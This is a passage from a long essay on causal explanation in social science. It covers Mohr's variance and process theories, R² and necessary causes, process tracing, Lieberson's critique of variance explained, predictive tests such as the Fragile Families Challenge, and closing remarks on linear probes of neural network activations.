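| Concepts | Variables, such as net use | Events, such as a bite |
| The cause is | Necessary and sufficient | Necessary only |
| Time order | Incidental | Essential |
| Path from cause to outcome | Stable | Open to chance |

Seddon's version of "necessary and sufficient" adds the condition that everything else stays equal, without which the phrase would seem far too strong for a regression. If rainfall and mosquitoes do not change, the expected number of cases changes if and only if net use changes. In *How IT Creates Business Value*, Soh and Markus give a variance theory the form "if more X, then more Y" and a process theory the form "if not X, then not Y". The process form does not extend to larger amounts of X or Y.

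Time order matters because the same events in a different order may not produce the same outcome. Suppose Ann has malaria and Ben does not. If a mosquito bites Ann and then bites Ben some weeks later, he may fall ill, but if it bites Ben first, he won't catch Ann's malaria from that bite. A data set that records only whether the mosquito bit each person would be identical in both cases.

Even events in the right order may not lead to malaria, because the mosquito can die before the parasites reach its saliva. Soh and Markus report that Mohr used the word "recipe" for a combination of necessary conditions, chance and outside forces in a particular order. Mohr thought researchers often left out the forces. Hall (1983) quotes him in *The Natural Logic of Management Policy Making* complaining that they tend to present the stages of a process but not what drives the movement from one stage to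 the next. In the malaria example, the parasites multiply and the mosquito needs blood. An account without those two facts would give little more than the order of the stages.

### Why a low R² does not count against a process theory

A cause can be strictly necessary for an outcome and still account for almost none of its variance. Suppose that infected mosquitoes bite a share p of a town's people, that a share q of those people fall ill, and that nobody else does. If bites and illness are both coded as 1 or 0, the variance between the bitten and the unbitten is p(1 − p)q², and the total variance of illness is pq(1 − pq). Dividing one by the other gives

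R² = q(1 − p) / (1 − pq)

If q is 1, a bite is sufficient as well as necessary, and R² is 1. But suppose the town has 10,000 people, infected mosquitoes bite half of them, and 4% of those bitten fall ill. All 200 patients were bitten, yet R² is 0.04 × 0.5 / 0.98, or about 0.02. If the mosquitoes bite nearly everyone, R² is close to 0, because nearly all the healthy people were bitten too.

Now suppose that 190 of the 200 patients take a malaria drug, and so do 10 healthy people. Taking the drug predicts malaria with an R² of 0.90. Ranking explanations by fit would put the drug far above the bite, just as the rash ranked above the solvent in the factory example. The process theory excludes the drug because the patients took it after they fell ill.

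A process theory like Mohr's does not predict how many bitten people will fall ill, so a low R² does not contradict it. It does imply that every malaria patient was bitten by an infected mosquito. A single exception would refute it, and there are some, because people can also catch malaria from a blood transfusion. Mohr's sequence is therefore necessary only for malaria that mosquitoes transmit. Narrowing the outcome in this way is reasonable, but a researcher who does so after every counterexample will end up with a theory that nothing can refute.

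Soh and Markus offer a process theory of how spending on information technology could make firms perform better. The evidence that it does so was mixed, and they cite a 1994 study that linked such spending to higher output but not to higher returns. They suggest that a firm must spend money to get useful systems and skills, that it needs these to improve its products or operations, and that its performance can benefit only after those improvements. Any step can fail, because managers may choose the wrong projects, staff may not use the system, or competitors may copy it. If this account is right, a weak correlation between spending and performance would not be surprising.

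The theory is also consistent with a strong correlation, which is a real weakness. It rules out firms that gained from technology without ever paying for any, but hardly anyone believed such firms existed. A chief executive setting a budget wants to know how often spending on technology pays off, and a list of necessary conditions doesn't provide that. The theory is more useful for finding out where a particular project went wrong, though Mohr warned that explaining a failure may require a very different process theory from the one that explains success.

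### Testing a sequence against the record

A finding counts against a process theory if it shows that a required event did not happen, that the events happened in the wrong order, or that a rival sequence fits the record better. Social scientists use the term "process tracing" for the search for such findings within a single case. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera classified its tests by what a researcher learns when a hypothesis passes or fails them, and James Mahoney later restated them in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions. A hypothesis must pass a "hoop test" to survive, but passing does not prove it. Passing a "smoking gun" test strongly confirms a hypothesis, but failing does not eliminate it. Some tests can both strongly confirm a hypothesis that passes and eliminate one that fails, but many can do neither.

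Hall's history of the Curtis Publishing Company, which owned the old *Saturday Evening Post*, shows how hard it can be to find conclusive evidence. Hall theorises that departments compete for power, that the department able to deal with the firm's most pressing uncertainty gains it, and that the winners direct money to themselves until a crisis removes them from power. In the 1940s the company was short of paper and then of printing capacity. Production costs rose from 48% of revenue in 1940 to 53% in 1947, while spending on promoting circulation fell from 30% to 23%. Then readership stopped growing. In 1950 the company raised its promotion spending by 19% but gained no readers, and its president resigned. By 1960 promotion took 41% of revenue.

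Hall's theory requires a crisis before a lasting change of direction. It passes this hoop test imperfectly, because the sharp rise in promotion spending came before the president left. The spending figures are not a smoking gun, because managers with no interest in departmental power would also have spent money on presses when printing capacity was scarce and on promotion when readers were scarce. Minutes of a meeting at which the circulation department took money from an unwilling production department would be better evidence. Hall calls the conclusions tentative because they rest on one company.

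Probability theory makes the comparison more exact. If H₁ and H₂ are two rival sequences and E is a piece of evidence, then

odds on H₁ after seeing E = odds before × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

In a hoop test, P(E | H₁) is close to 1, so the absence of E counts heavily against H₁. In a smoking-gun test, P(E | H₂) is close to 0. Curtis's spending figures are about equally likely under both stories, so they barely change the odds. Suppose that minutes of such a quarrel would have a 30% chance of surviving if Hall is right and a 3% chance if the rival story is right. Finding them would multiply the odds on Hall's theory by 10, and not finding them would multiply the odds by 0.70/0.97, or about 0.72.

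Those percentages are invented. A researcher studying a real firm would usually base them on judgement or on a further theory about how firms behave and what they write down. Researchers with the same archive may therefore disagree about how surprising a document is, whereas anyone using the same data and equation will calculate the same R².

### Whether to mix the two forms

Mohr wanted researchers to keep variance theories and process theories separate. He called the tendency to blur them "an obstacle, a distraction, a derailer of purpose" (quoted in Shaw and Jarvenpaa, 1997, *Process Models in Information Systems*).

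Seddon found an example of the trouble this can cause in William DeLone and Ephraim McLean's well-known diagram of what makes an information system successful. One arrow runs from "use" to "individual impact". In a variance theory, the arrow means that more hours of use bring more benefit, whereas in a process theory it means only that nobody benefits from a system before someone uses it. The process claim can be true when the variance claim is false, for example if people spend long hours on a system because it is slow. Seddon identified three meanings of "use" in the diagram: a stand-in for benefits, a behaviour to be predicted, and a step in a process. Seddon's revised version drops the process meaning and splits the rest into two variance models.

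Shaw and Jarvenpaa disagreed with Mohr about mixing variance and process theories. They classified models by whether the concepts are events, variables or a mixture; whether the relationship between the concepts is sequential, merely temporal (the same thing measured at different times) or neither; and whether the path from one concept to the next is predictable. Of the 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 resulting types, one is a pure process model, one is a pure variance model, and 16 are hybrids.

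They then classified studies of information systems published between 1989 and 1996 and found four of the hybrids in use:

- Events in sequence, with variables describing the context. Newman and Sabherwal followed the stages of a software project while tracking how threatened the users felt and how much power each side had.
- Variables in sequence, with an unpredictable path. Poole and DeSanctis found that groups moved further towards consensus when they used their decision software as its designers intended.
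- Variables in sequence, with fixed relationships. Abdel-Hamid and Madnick simulated software development with 22 variables, and concluded that managers should spend about 10% to 20% on quality assurance.
- One variable over time. Soh, Ang and Neo counted the business areas that 215 organisations automated over 21 years, and found that most of the activity came in the first two.

Shaw and Jarvenpaa argue that neither pure form could have produced these results, and that this refutes Mohr. Their best case is the study of software projects, which describes how user resistance could turn a conflict into a project that the users dominated, and how the developers' efforts to regain power could then lead to cooperation. The feelings and the events affect each other, so leaving out either would lose part of the explanation. The count of automated business areas is a weaker case, because Shaw and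 Jarvenpaa themselves say that this type of model describes a phenomenon and does not explain it. The survey also does not show how common hybrids are, because it included only studies with at least one feature of a process model, which excluded pure variance models.

They also left out one of Mohr's own dimensions, whether a cause is only necessary or also sufficient. They considered it abstract and philosophically debatable, and thought it would complicate the classification without helping anyone understand the models. This was a sensible simplification for a literature review, but it weakens their reply to Mohr, because an arrow that could mean either "more use, more benefit" or "no use, no benefit" is ambiguous on the dimension they omitted. Their examples show that a useful model can include both events and variables, but the modeller still has to state what each arrow means.

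### Later versions of the distinction

The distinction became especially influential in information systems research, largely through Markus and Robey's *Information Technology and Organizational Change* (1988). They classified theories by what the theories take to drive change, by their logical structure, which is where Mohr's distinction belongs, and by whether they concern individuals, organisations or whole societies. Markus and Robey observed that most research on the effects of information technology used variance theories. Paré and colleagues returned to the subject twenty years later in *Re-examining the causal structure of information technology impact research* (2008). In *Process Theory* (2021), Niederman was still urging doctoral students to take up process theory and admitted that the field did not yet have the infrastructure for it.

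In sociology, Andrew Abbott made a broader criticism in *Transcending General Linear Reality* (1988). He argued that sociologists had come to picture the social world as their regression equations require, with fixed entities whose attributes vary and results that don't depend on the order of events. Stanley Lieberson and Freda Lynn later recommended evolutionary biology as a model for sociology, partly because it explains events it could not have predicted.

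Other writers have tried to make Mohr's distinction less rigid. Andrew Van de Ven and Marshall Scott Poole, writing about organisational change in 2005, separated two questions: whether an organisation is a thing that changes or is itself a process, and whether to study it by measuring variables or by narrating events. Either answer to the first can be combined with either answer to the second. Burton-Jones, McLean and Monod (2015), in *Theoretical perspectives in IS research*, recommend replacing the dichotomy with a wider range of concepts and relationships, from which researchers would choose those that fit their study.

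### Counterfactuals, causes and data

A process theory tells what did happen, but it still relies on a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Every malaria patient slept at some point between the bite and the fever, so sleep precedes every case just as the bite does, and the sequence of events alone is no reason to treat them differently. The bite belongs in the explanation because preventing it would have prevented the illness, whereas keeping the patient awake would not.

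The word "necessary" in Mohr's definition already implies that comparison. Mingers and Standing, in *Why things happen*, describe the counterfactual analysis of causation as the view that A causes B if B would not have occurred without A, which makes A a necessary cause. Anyone who calls a step in a process necessary is making a counterfactual claim and has to support it with an experiment, a comparison with other cases, or background knowledge. Biologists have supplied the background knowledge for malaria, but historians of a publishing company have much less to draw on.

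Mohr proposed an alternative to the counterfactual approach in 1996, based on physical causation, and some cases favour something like it. If two infected mosquitoes bite the same person on the same night, preventing either bite might not have prevented the illness. Yet the parasites that took hold may all have come from one mosquito. Detailed evidence about the process, such as where the parasites came from, could then identify that mosquito, whereas simply comparing outcomes with and without each bite would wrongly suggest that neither was responsible. But tracing the parasites helps only because biologists already know that parasites cause the disease.

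The two forms of theory do not correspond to two kinds of cause, either. Mingers and Standing point out that Markus and Robey's scheme classifies the structure of theories, not the nature of causation itself. An event is easy to turn into a variable that equals 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If five events must all happen to produce an outcome, and together they are enough, the structural equation is

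Y = A × B × C × D × E

If any of the five is 0, Y is 0, which is what "necessary" means. To include time order, the modeller can define D as "the mosquito bites a second person after the parasites have reached its saliva". If the five events are independent and each has a 50% chance of happening, each one alone accounts for 1/31 of the variance of Y, or about 3%, although all five together determine Y completely. Most of the variance in Mohr's recipe is therefore interaction, which Lewontin showed nobody can divide among separate causes.

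Variance theories differ from process theories in what they predict, not only in the kind of data they use. Crowston (2000), in *Process as Theory in Information Systems Research*, notes that a process theory also makes predictions, but about how events unfold. It also indicates which events could have happened in a different order. If one activity uses something that another produces, it has to come after it, while activities that do not depend on each other can happen in any order. A restaurant cannot seat a party before a table is free, but the kitchen can chop onions at any time. A regression of the restaurant's takings on its staffing levels might fit very well without distinguishing these cases.

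In practice, the two kinds of theory differ in how much of the mechanism they specify. A variance theory of malaria can be right about the effect of bed nets without describing how the disease spreads, which makes it causally adequate in the weaker sense. To be adequate in the stronger sense, as a process theory must be, it would also have to get the intermediate steps right. A simplified copy of a neural network fails that stronger test if it reaches the right output through different intermediate steps.

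More steps do not always make a better explanation. One researcher Shaw and Jarvenpaa interviewed remarked that nobody would want theories about electrons in a house's wiring diagram. The right amount of detail depends on what someone might want to change. A health ministry that distributes nets needs to know that mosquitoes carry the disease and bite at night, while a chemist designing a drug needs to know what the parasites do in the fortnight after the bite.

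## Lieberson's critique of variance explained and of prediction, 1985 to 2002, and the replies

A process theory does not predict amounts, so R² is of little use for judging it. The American sociologist Stanley Lieberson, who had done quantitative research for many years, argued in *Making It Count* (1985) that R² is a poor guide to variance theories as well. According to Vallet (2004), in *À propos d'un ouvrage peu connu dans la sociologie française*, the book's central thesis is that sociologists rarely run experiments but analyse their data as if they had.

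Lieberson called some research questions "undoable" because they were impossible in principle, premature, too complicated, or pointless given what people already know. According to Vallet, he denied that researchers could judge how important a cause is, either by itself or compared with other causes, from the share of variance it explains. He also saw no reason why a good theory should account for as much variance as possible.

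### Causes that do not vary

Lieberson thought that sociologists mistook explaining why one person is richer than another for explaining why a society has rich and poor people. He wanted them to ask first why a social arrangement exists at all, and to study the variations later.

Suppose a physicist drops a hundred balls of different materials from a ten-metre tower and times them. Without air, every ball would land after about 1.43 seconds. With air, the lighter balls take a little longer, and the physicist can account for nearly all the differences using each ball's weight and size. Gravity's share of the variance is zero because gravity is the same for every ball. In the formula R² = b²v / (b²v + s), the variance v of the cause is 0, so R² is 0 however large the effect b is. Ranking causes by variance explained would therefore put air resistance first and omit gravity. This is the extreme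 case of Lewontin's point that shares of variance apply only to the population in which they are measured.

The example also poses a problem for Lieberson, because the hundred drops contain no evidence about what gravity does. To find out, the physicist has to compare them with drops under different gravity, such as on the Moon, where the same fall takes about 3.5 seconds. A sociologist who asks why a social arrangement exists likewise needs to compare it with arrangements in another period or society, or run an experiment. Following Lieberson's advice therefore requires wider variation than a single survey usually contains.

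Even a comparison between countries may not be wide enough. Vallet repeats Lieberson's example of a researcher who wants to know how entering the Second World War affected births in Norway. The researcher might compare Norway with neutral Sweden, but Swedish births also rose and fell with the main episodes of the war, so subtracting one country's figures from the other's could remove much of the effect. Lieberson called this problem contamination and expected it wherever people anticipate events or react to what happens elsewhere.

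Freese (2008), in *Genetics and the Social Science Explanation of Individual Outcomes*, describes a case in which the causes of a trend differ from the causes of variation. Obesity rates in the United States have risen a great deal, and genetic change in the population cannot explain the rise. Yet genetic differences account for a substantial share of the variation in who is obese. Some obese adults would have stayed thin either with different genes or with the same genes a century earlier, when calories cost more. A survey of today's adults would reveal much about the effect of genes but little about the effect of cheap food, since it is available to nearly all of them.

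### Who is affected and how many

Lieberson also thought that trying to explain more variance leads researchers to study individuals, because most of the variation is at that level. The results may then have no bearing on a theory about groups.

If ten people play musical chairs with eight chairs and the two slowest always end up standing, relative speed accounts for all of the variance in who gets a seat. But the number of people standing depends only on the number of chairs. Training one slow player may help that player, but making all ten players equally faster helps nobody. The speed model is therefore causally adequate for interventions on one player at a time but useless for an intervention on everyone. Unemployment may work similarly when jobs are scarce. Qualifications then help explain who is out of work, but giving everyone more of them would not create many jobs.

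According to Vallet, Lieberson's rule is that evidence from a lower level cannot help to judge a proposition about a higher one. This rule is too strong. If lime juice prevents scurvy in each sailor who drinks it, whatever the other sailors drink, then an admiral can use evidence about individual sailors to predict the rate of scurvy in the fleet. The rule is sound when people compete for a limited number of places or affect one another's outcomes in some other way.

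### Basic and superficial causes

In Lieberson's best-known example, black Americans on average earn less and have less education than white Americans. Suppose, with invented figures, that the income gap is $5,000 a year, the education gap is two years of schooling, and each year of schooling goes with $1,000 more income. Education then statistically explains $2,000 of the income gap, or 40%. This does not establish that closing the education gap would close 40% of the income gap.

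Lieberson distinguished between basic and superficial causes. Education is a basic cause of the income gap if changing the education gap changes the income gap. It is a superficial cause if closing the education gap leaves the income gap unchanged and only changes how it is explained statistically.

| Part of the income gap | Before | Education gap closed, education basic | Education gap closed, education superficial |
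|---|---|---|---|
| Due to schooling, statistically | $2,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Everything else | $3,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $5,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |

The regression that produced the "before" column fits equally well in both cases. Employers who want to keep the best jobs for white workers might ask for diplomas while white workers have more of them, and switch to personal recommendations once white workers lose that advantage. Vallet explains that education would then lose weight in determining income, or some other superficial cause would appear to gain importance. The basic cause could be racial discrimination, which the regression did not include.

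A regression can predict the effect of an intervention only if the rest of the mechanism stays the same. When the intervention changes a superficial cause, the rest of the mechanism reacts. It may react only to a large change, so a single black worker who earned a degree might well have a higher income, even if giving everyone a degree would leave the income gap unchanged.

Lieberson wanted researchers to identify basic causes by tracking how the supposed causes and the outcome changed together in populations over time. This is better than using a single survey, but it is not conclusive. For example, if the education gap narrowed over a decade and the income gap did not, education would look like a superficial cause, even if schooling had a real benefit that was cancelled out because discrimination worsened for unrelated reasons. The test therefore depends on an assumption about what else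 changed, and Lieberson had criticised regressions for depending on very similar assumptions.

The label "superficial" can also make a real cause sound unreal. Freese discusses societies that discriminate against people with darker skin, a heritable trait. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel had argued that in such cases discrimination, not genes, is the real cause of the outcome. Freese replies that both are real causes and that an explanation has to describe how they combine to produce the outcome. That seems right, though a reformer would still have good reason to focus on the discrimination.

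### Causes that cannot be undone

Researchers usually assume that if raising X raises Y, lowering X will bring Y back down. Lieberson called a process reversible if Y returns to its original level when X does, and irreversible if it does not. Many processes are partly irreversible. A regression with one coefficient for X cannot represent the difference between the two kinds of process.

In the factory example, each additional unit of solvent made a worker's illness one unit worse. Suppose instead that the solvent scars the lungs permanently, so that illness depends on the highest level a worker has ever breathed. If nobody has ever changed benches, a survey of the workers will produce the same slope of 1 and the same R² of 0.5 as before. But ventilation that lowers the solvent by one unit will protect only workers who arrive later, and will not cure anyone who is already ill.

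Vallet notes that this can mislead people in two ways. A government may try to solve a problem by removing its original cause, and fail. Researchers may then wrongly conclude that they had misidentified the cause. In the factory, the manager might decide that the solvent had been harmless because the ventilation didn't help.

Lieberson concluded that evidence about what started a problem is generally different from evidence about what would end it. He also pressed sociologists to collect data on the same people or places over time, because data from a single date can rarely support a causal conclusion. By 2004, Vallet thought sociologists were starting to do so.

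### Control variables that make an estimate worse

Researchers often compare conditions that people have chosen for themselves. If pupils at private schools do better than pupils at public schools, the schools may be better, or they may attract pupils who would have done well anywhere. The standard remedy is to control for measured differences by comparing pupils who are alike in, for example, family background. Researchers know that this correction is incomplete. Lieberson showed that a partial correction can make the estimate less accurate, although most researchers assume that it improves the estimate or at worst does no harm.

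In this example with invented numbers, the type of school has no effect on test scores, coming from a well-off family adds 10 points, and being ambitious adds another 10. Half of all pupils attend private schools, where 30% are well off and 70% are ambitious, perhaps because the schools offer many scholarships. In the public schools, 70% are well off and 30% are ambitious. Within each type of school, ambition and family background are unrelated.

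| | Private average | Public average | Apparent effect of private school |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pupils | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Well-off pupils only | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| Other pupils only | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The raw comparison is correct because the private schools' advantage in ambition cancels their disadvantage in family background. Controlling for family background removes only the disadvantage, so the estimated effect of private school moves from the true value of 0 to a false value of 4, even though R² rises from 0 to 0.5.

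Family background is a real cause of the scores and comes before them, so it is not a "bad control" like the rash. The problem comes from ambition, which nobody measured. The philosopher Daniel Little, in *Quasi-experimental data?*, describes a similar case with college athletes. Two students may have the same parental income and high school grades, but the one who chose athletics may still differ from the other in ways that affect college grades. Little quotes Lieberson's view that such research "almost inevitably runs into a profound selectivity issue".

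According to Vallet, Lieberson held that controlling for a variable is probably appropriate only when it turns out to be unnecessary. If the control leaves the estimate unchanged, that is a good sign that the groups resemble those in an experiment. If the estimate changes, the researcher should find out why the control is related to the supposed cause before drawing conclusions about effects.

The second half of this advice is better than the first. In the school example, the estimate changes from 0 to 4, and a researcher who asked why might discover the scholarships and then the ambition. But an unchanged estimate is weak evidence of anything. If both types of school had the same share of well-off pupils, the apparent effect would be 4 with or without the control, and the true effect would still be 0. The advice is also too pessimistic when researchers know how people ended up in each group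 and have measured what mattered.

Reviewers gave the book a mixed reception. The criminologist Richard Berk wrote that it should force quantitative sociology "back to fundamentals". Vallet lists the objections: the solutions in the second half did not match the criticisms in the first, Lieberson never defined the "experiments" and "quasi-experiments" he wrote about, and he was behind on statistical work on selection bias. Lieberson had acknowledged some of that work but doubted it would succeed.

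### Evolutionary biology as a model

In *Barking up the Wrong Branch* (2002), Lieberson and Lynn proposed replacing the ideal of the experiment with a model taken from evolutionary biology, which they thought would have served sociologists better than the physics they had imitated. Darwin, like sociologists, had to work mainly with observations. He explained an enormous variety of them with a fairly simple theory and no long list of independent variables, and biologists found the theory useful while much of the evidence, and much of the theory itself, was still missing.

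Biologists do not judge natural selection by how much variance it explains. It operates in every species, so its presence would explain no variance in a comparison between species, much like gravity in the tower. They also do not reject the theory because nobody could have used it two hundred million years ago to predict that there would be giraffes. Lieberson and Lynn therefore argue that a theory can be a scientific success without meeting the standards of variance explained or prediction that sociologists apply to their own work.

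But biologists do use both standards for narrower purposes. Animal breeders predict how far offspring will exceed the herd's average by multiplying a trait's heritability (strictly, the share of its variance due to additive genetic effects) by how far the chosen parents exceed that average. If the heritability of milk yield is 0.3 and the chosen parents are 10 units above average, their offspring should be about 3 units above it. This prediction from a share of variance often works well for a generation or so. Evolutionary biologists can do without forecasts of the distant future, but they have made good use of predictions about evidence that nobody had yet seen. In 1862, Darwin predicted that there must be a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar of a Madagascan orchid with a very long nectar tube, and naturalists described such a moth four decades later.

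Giving up both standards also makes it harder to reject a bad theory, because its supporters can say that the evidence is incomplete and that the theory was never supposed to predict anything.

Six years later, Lieberson and Horwich wrote in *Implication Analysis* that no mechanical standard is adequate for judging theories, and they named variance explained and predictive power among the standards that researchers wrongly apply mechanically. Their procedure comes from the statistician R. A. Fisher. When asked how to get from association to causation without experiments, he answered, "Make your theories elaborate." He meant that researchers should work out as many different consequences of a causal hypothesis as they can and then check each one.

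Research on smoking and lung cancer is the model case. If smoking causes the disease, death rates should be higher for heavy smokers than for light smokers, higher for people who started young than for those who started late, and higher for people who quit recently than for those who quit long ago. Some other cause might produce one of these patterns, but it would be unlikely to produce all of them. Lieberson and Horwich propose that researchers test the main rival theories in the same way. If the results are mixed, researchers should weigh the quality of the evidence on each side before rejecting any theory.

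One of their examples comes from Lieberson's own earlier work. Americans around 1900 commonly believed that immigrants from north-western Europe did better than those from southern, central and eastern Europe because they were superior people. The north-western groups had also arrived earlier, so it was difficult to separate the effects of origin and arrival time. After 1945, Australia admitted large numbers of both groups at the same time. Lieberson compared them on measures including work, housing, intermarriage and social problems, and found no evidence that the north-western groups were superior. Lieberson and Horwich admit that Australia after 1945 differed from the United States in 1900, but the comparison held arrival time constant.

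A second example shows how hard it is to reject a theory by this method. The sociologist Victor Nee had argued from Chinese evidence that a move from state socialism to markets raises the rewards for education and enterprise and lowers those for political position. Theodore Gerber and Michael Hout derived 16 hypotheses from this theory, checked them against five years of Russian survey data, and concluded that the data contradicted it. Nee answered that some of the hypotheses did not follow from his theory, and that Russia might not have had a market economy in those years. Lieberson and Horwich regard the exchange as a good example of progress, since other researchers joined in and the theory became more refined. They may be right, but the defender of a worthless theory could have made the same two replies, and the procedure relies on the judgement of later researchers to tell the difference.

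### The case for predictive tests

The sociologist Duncan Watts argued in 2014 that judgement of this kind is unreliable. In his view, sociologists depend on common sense more than they realise. When they explain why people did something, they imagine themselves in the same position, and if the action then makes sense, they feel they have found its cause, even though an explanation can make an action understandable without being true.

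In a 1949 review of a large study of American soldiers, Paul Lazarsfeld listed several supposed findings, such as that men from rural areas were in better spirits than men from cities, and gave a plausible reason for each. He then revealed that the study had found the opposite in every case. Readers who had accepted his explanations could presumably have explained the real findings just as easily.

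Watts's remedy was to test explanations by their predictions. These can concern general patterns or probabilities rather than specific events such as revolutions, and they can be tested on old data, provided that the researcher did not use those data to construct the explanation. He expected that explanations that passed such tests would often be less satisfying as stories.

On this broad definition, Watts was closer to Lieberson than their wording suggests. Fisher's elaborate theories make many predictions, and the Australian comparison tested the American theory on data that had not been used to form it. But Lieberson thought that sociologists were too quick to reject a theory after a bad result, and Watts worried that they hardly ever ran tests that a theory could fail.

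Some evidence supports Watts's worry. Shmueli reports that she and Otto Koppius searched 1,072 papers published in two leading information systems journals between 1990 and 2006 and found only 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims. Only seven of those built or tested a predictive model properly. She also argues that prediction gives researchers a straightforward way to compare rival theories and to check whether a theory has any practical relevance. Explanations are harder to contradict than predictions, which are either accurate or not.

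Shmueli nevertheless insists that predicting and explaining are different goals. One reason is that theories are about concepts, such as a shopper's trust in a website, while predictions use measurements, such as answers to a questionnaire. A true theory can predict badly because the questionnaire is poor. Another reason is her demonstration that a wrong model can predict better than the true one. The earlier example with a single small cause becomes more troublesome when causes are correlated. Take

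Y = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + e

where X₁ and X₂ have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and e has variance σ². Leaving X₂ out of the model adds about b₂²(1 − ρ²) to the expected squared error. The factor 1 − ρ² is there because X₁ stands in for the part of X₂ that it is correlated with. In return, the researcher has one fewer coefficient to estimate from n cases, which saves about σ²/n. The wrong model therefore predicts better whenever

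b₂²(1 − ρ²) < σ²/n

If b₁ and b₂ are both 0.1 and σ² is 1, the threshold is about 100 cases when the causes are uncorrelated, as before, and about 530 when their correlation is 0.9. At that correlation, the wrong model's coefficient on X₁ is about 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, nearly double the true effect. A researcher with 300 cases who chose the model with the better expected score on new data would then choose the one that is wrong about the effect of X₁. Collecting more cases would eventually solve this problem, but it would not help in the factory example, where the rash predicts illness better than the solvent does in a sample of any size.

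Jake Hofman, Watts and colleagues tried to combine the two goals in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (2021). They classified research by how far it estimates causal effects and how far it tests predictions of outcomes. They observed that little research does both, and called for more that does, under the name "integrative modelling". An integrative model has to predict outcomes in situations unlike those it was built on, including situations that someone has deliberately changed.

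This proposal answers most of Lieberson's objections to R². In the factory, an integrative test would use both models to predict how ill the workers will be after a month of skin cream. The rash model would fail, despite its R² of 0.89 on ordinary workers, and the solvent model would pass. Such a test measures causal adequacy in the weaker sense. A test after closing the education gap would likewise separate basic causes from superficial ones. But sociologists can rarely close an education gap, so most of their predictive tests use new cases in which nobody has intervened.

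### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test of that kind is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues published in 2020. It used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around the year 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. The organisers supplied 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and the age of nine, and asked researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15. These were the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether it had faced eviction, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

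Participants received the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored the final predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025), which reanalyses some of the results, reports that there were 160 teams and that their methods differed considerably. Some teams built their models from theory and earlier research, while others started with as many variables as possible.

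The score was R² on the held-back families, with the training families' average as the baseline prediction. The best scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades, and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. A regression with four predictors did only slightly worse than the best entries.

For Watts's side, only a predictive test could have revealed this kind of result. Researchers had published hundreds of papers using the same study, and readers might have supposed that social scientists understood fairly well why some of these children's lives went better than others. The organisers wrote that the field had to reconcile its belief that it understood these lives with its inability to predict them. The more complicated models performed about as well as a four-variable regression, which also suggests that they had found little that was new.

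Lieberson's side can reply that the Challenge was about variation among individuals. Every family lived under the same federal laws on welfare and housing, so those laws could not add to a team's R². A winning score would not have identified a cause either, because hardship at age nine is a good predictor of hardship at 15, whatever caused both. And if a new cash benefit reduced every family's hardship by the same large amount, the R² of a refitted model would not change.

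Both replies are fair and concern different claims. The low scores are strong evidence against any claim to know which children will struggle, but only weak evidence about whether a given policy would help.

The scores are also hard to compare across outcomes. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that in the training data 21% of carers had lost a job, but only 6% of families had faced eviction. Suppose that a model identifies a tenth of families whose risk is five times that of the rest. For eviction, the risks would be about 21% in that tenth and 4% in the rest, giving an R² of about 0.05. For job loss, they would be about 75% and 15%, giving an R² of about 0.20. An R² of 0.05 for eviction could therefore reflect a difference in risk that would matter to a housing charity.

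Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, later interviewed 40 carefully chosen families from the study to find out why life outcomes are so hard to predict. They think the sources of unpredictability they found may apply broadly. How one reads the scores depends on the kind of source. A parent's death when the child is 12 cannot appear in data that end at age nine, and a better theory of childhood would not fix that. The survey could have recorded a helpful neighbour if it had included questions about neighbours. Some patterns may have been in the data but too weak to detect with a few thousand families. Only the first of these limits applies to every explanation that relies on the early years alone.

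### Chance or undiscovered causes

Freese had already argued that social scientists should not be too quick to attribute a low R² to chance. He names Lieberson's 1985 book among the works that took poor fit as a reason to think that individual lives are largely a matter of probability. Against this view, he lists 50 characteristics, including education, earnings, divorce and eating breakfast, for which at least one study had reported a heritability of 0.25 or more. He concludes that individual lives are more orderly than the usual R² values suggest, and that much of this order lies in psychological differences that social surveys seldom measure.

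The argument depends on a variance share, so Lewontin's warnings apply to it. Freese accepts that the exact figures are doubtful, and he treats a genetic effect as a placeholder for something not yet understood about how people's minds and bodies influence what they do. He also uses the genetic findings to criticize the common practice of estimating a single regression coefficient for everyone. Growing up in the same family seems to do surprisingly little to make siblings alike, perhaps because the same experience affects people differently. If so, a single coefficient would be misleading even if it came from a perfect experiment.

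*Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) supports his suspicion that better measurements would reveal more order. The study used language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, to predict the cognitive ability and education of British children born in 1958 from essays they wrote at the age of 11. The predictions were close to, or better than, those from genetic data or expert assessments. The data cover only one generation in one country, and the paper states that prediction is not enough to explain what connects the essays with the outcomes. An essay can reflect a child's vocabulary, home, teachers and ambitions. Someone who wanted to improve children's education would still not know which of these to change, and coaching children to write more impressive essays might not help.

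## Probes and the difference between what a network encodes and what it uses

The same problem arises in neural networks, where an activation may predict a property of the input that the rest of the network does not use. Researchers usually make such predictions with a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from the network's activations.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network's activations indicate which words are nouns. The researcher runs labelled sentences through the network, records the activation h for each word, and fits

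p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here p is the probability that the word is a noun. Fitting adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, and does not change the network. This probe is linear because it only takes a weighted sum of the numbers in h. Some researchers instead use a small neural network as the probe, which can detect more complicated patterns.

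A probe's score is usually its accuracy on held-out examples. For yes-or-no properties, many researchers prefer AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Both accuracy and AUROC measure predictive fit, as R² does.

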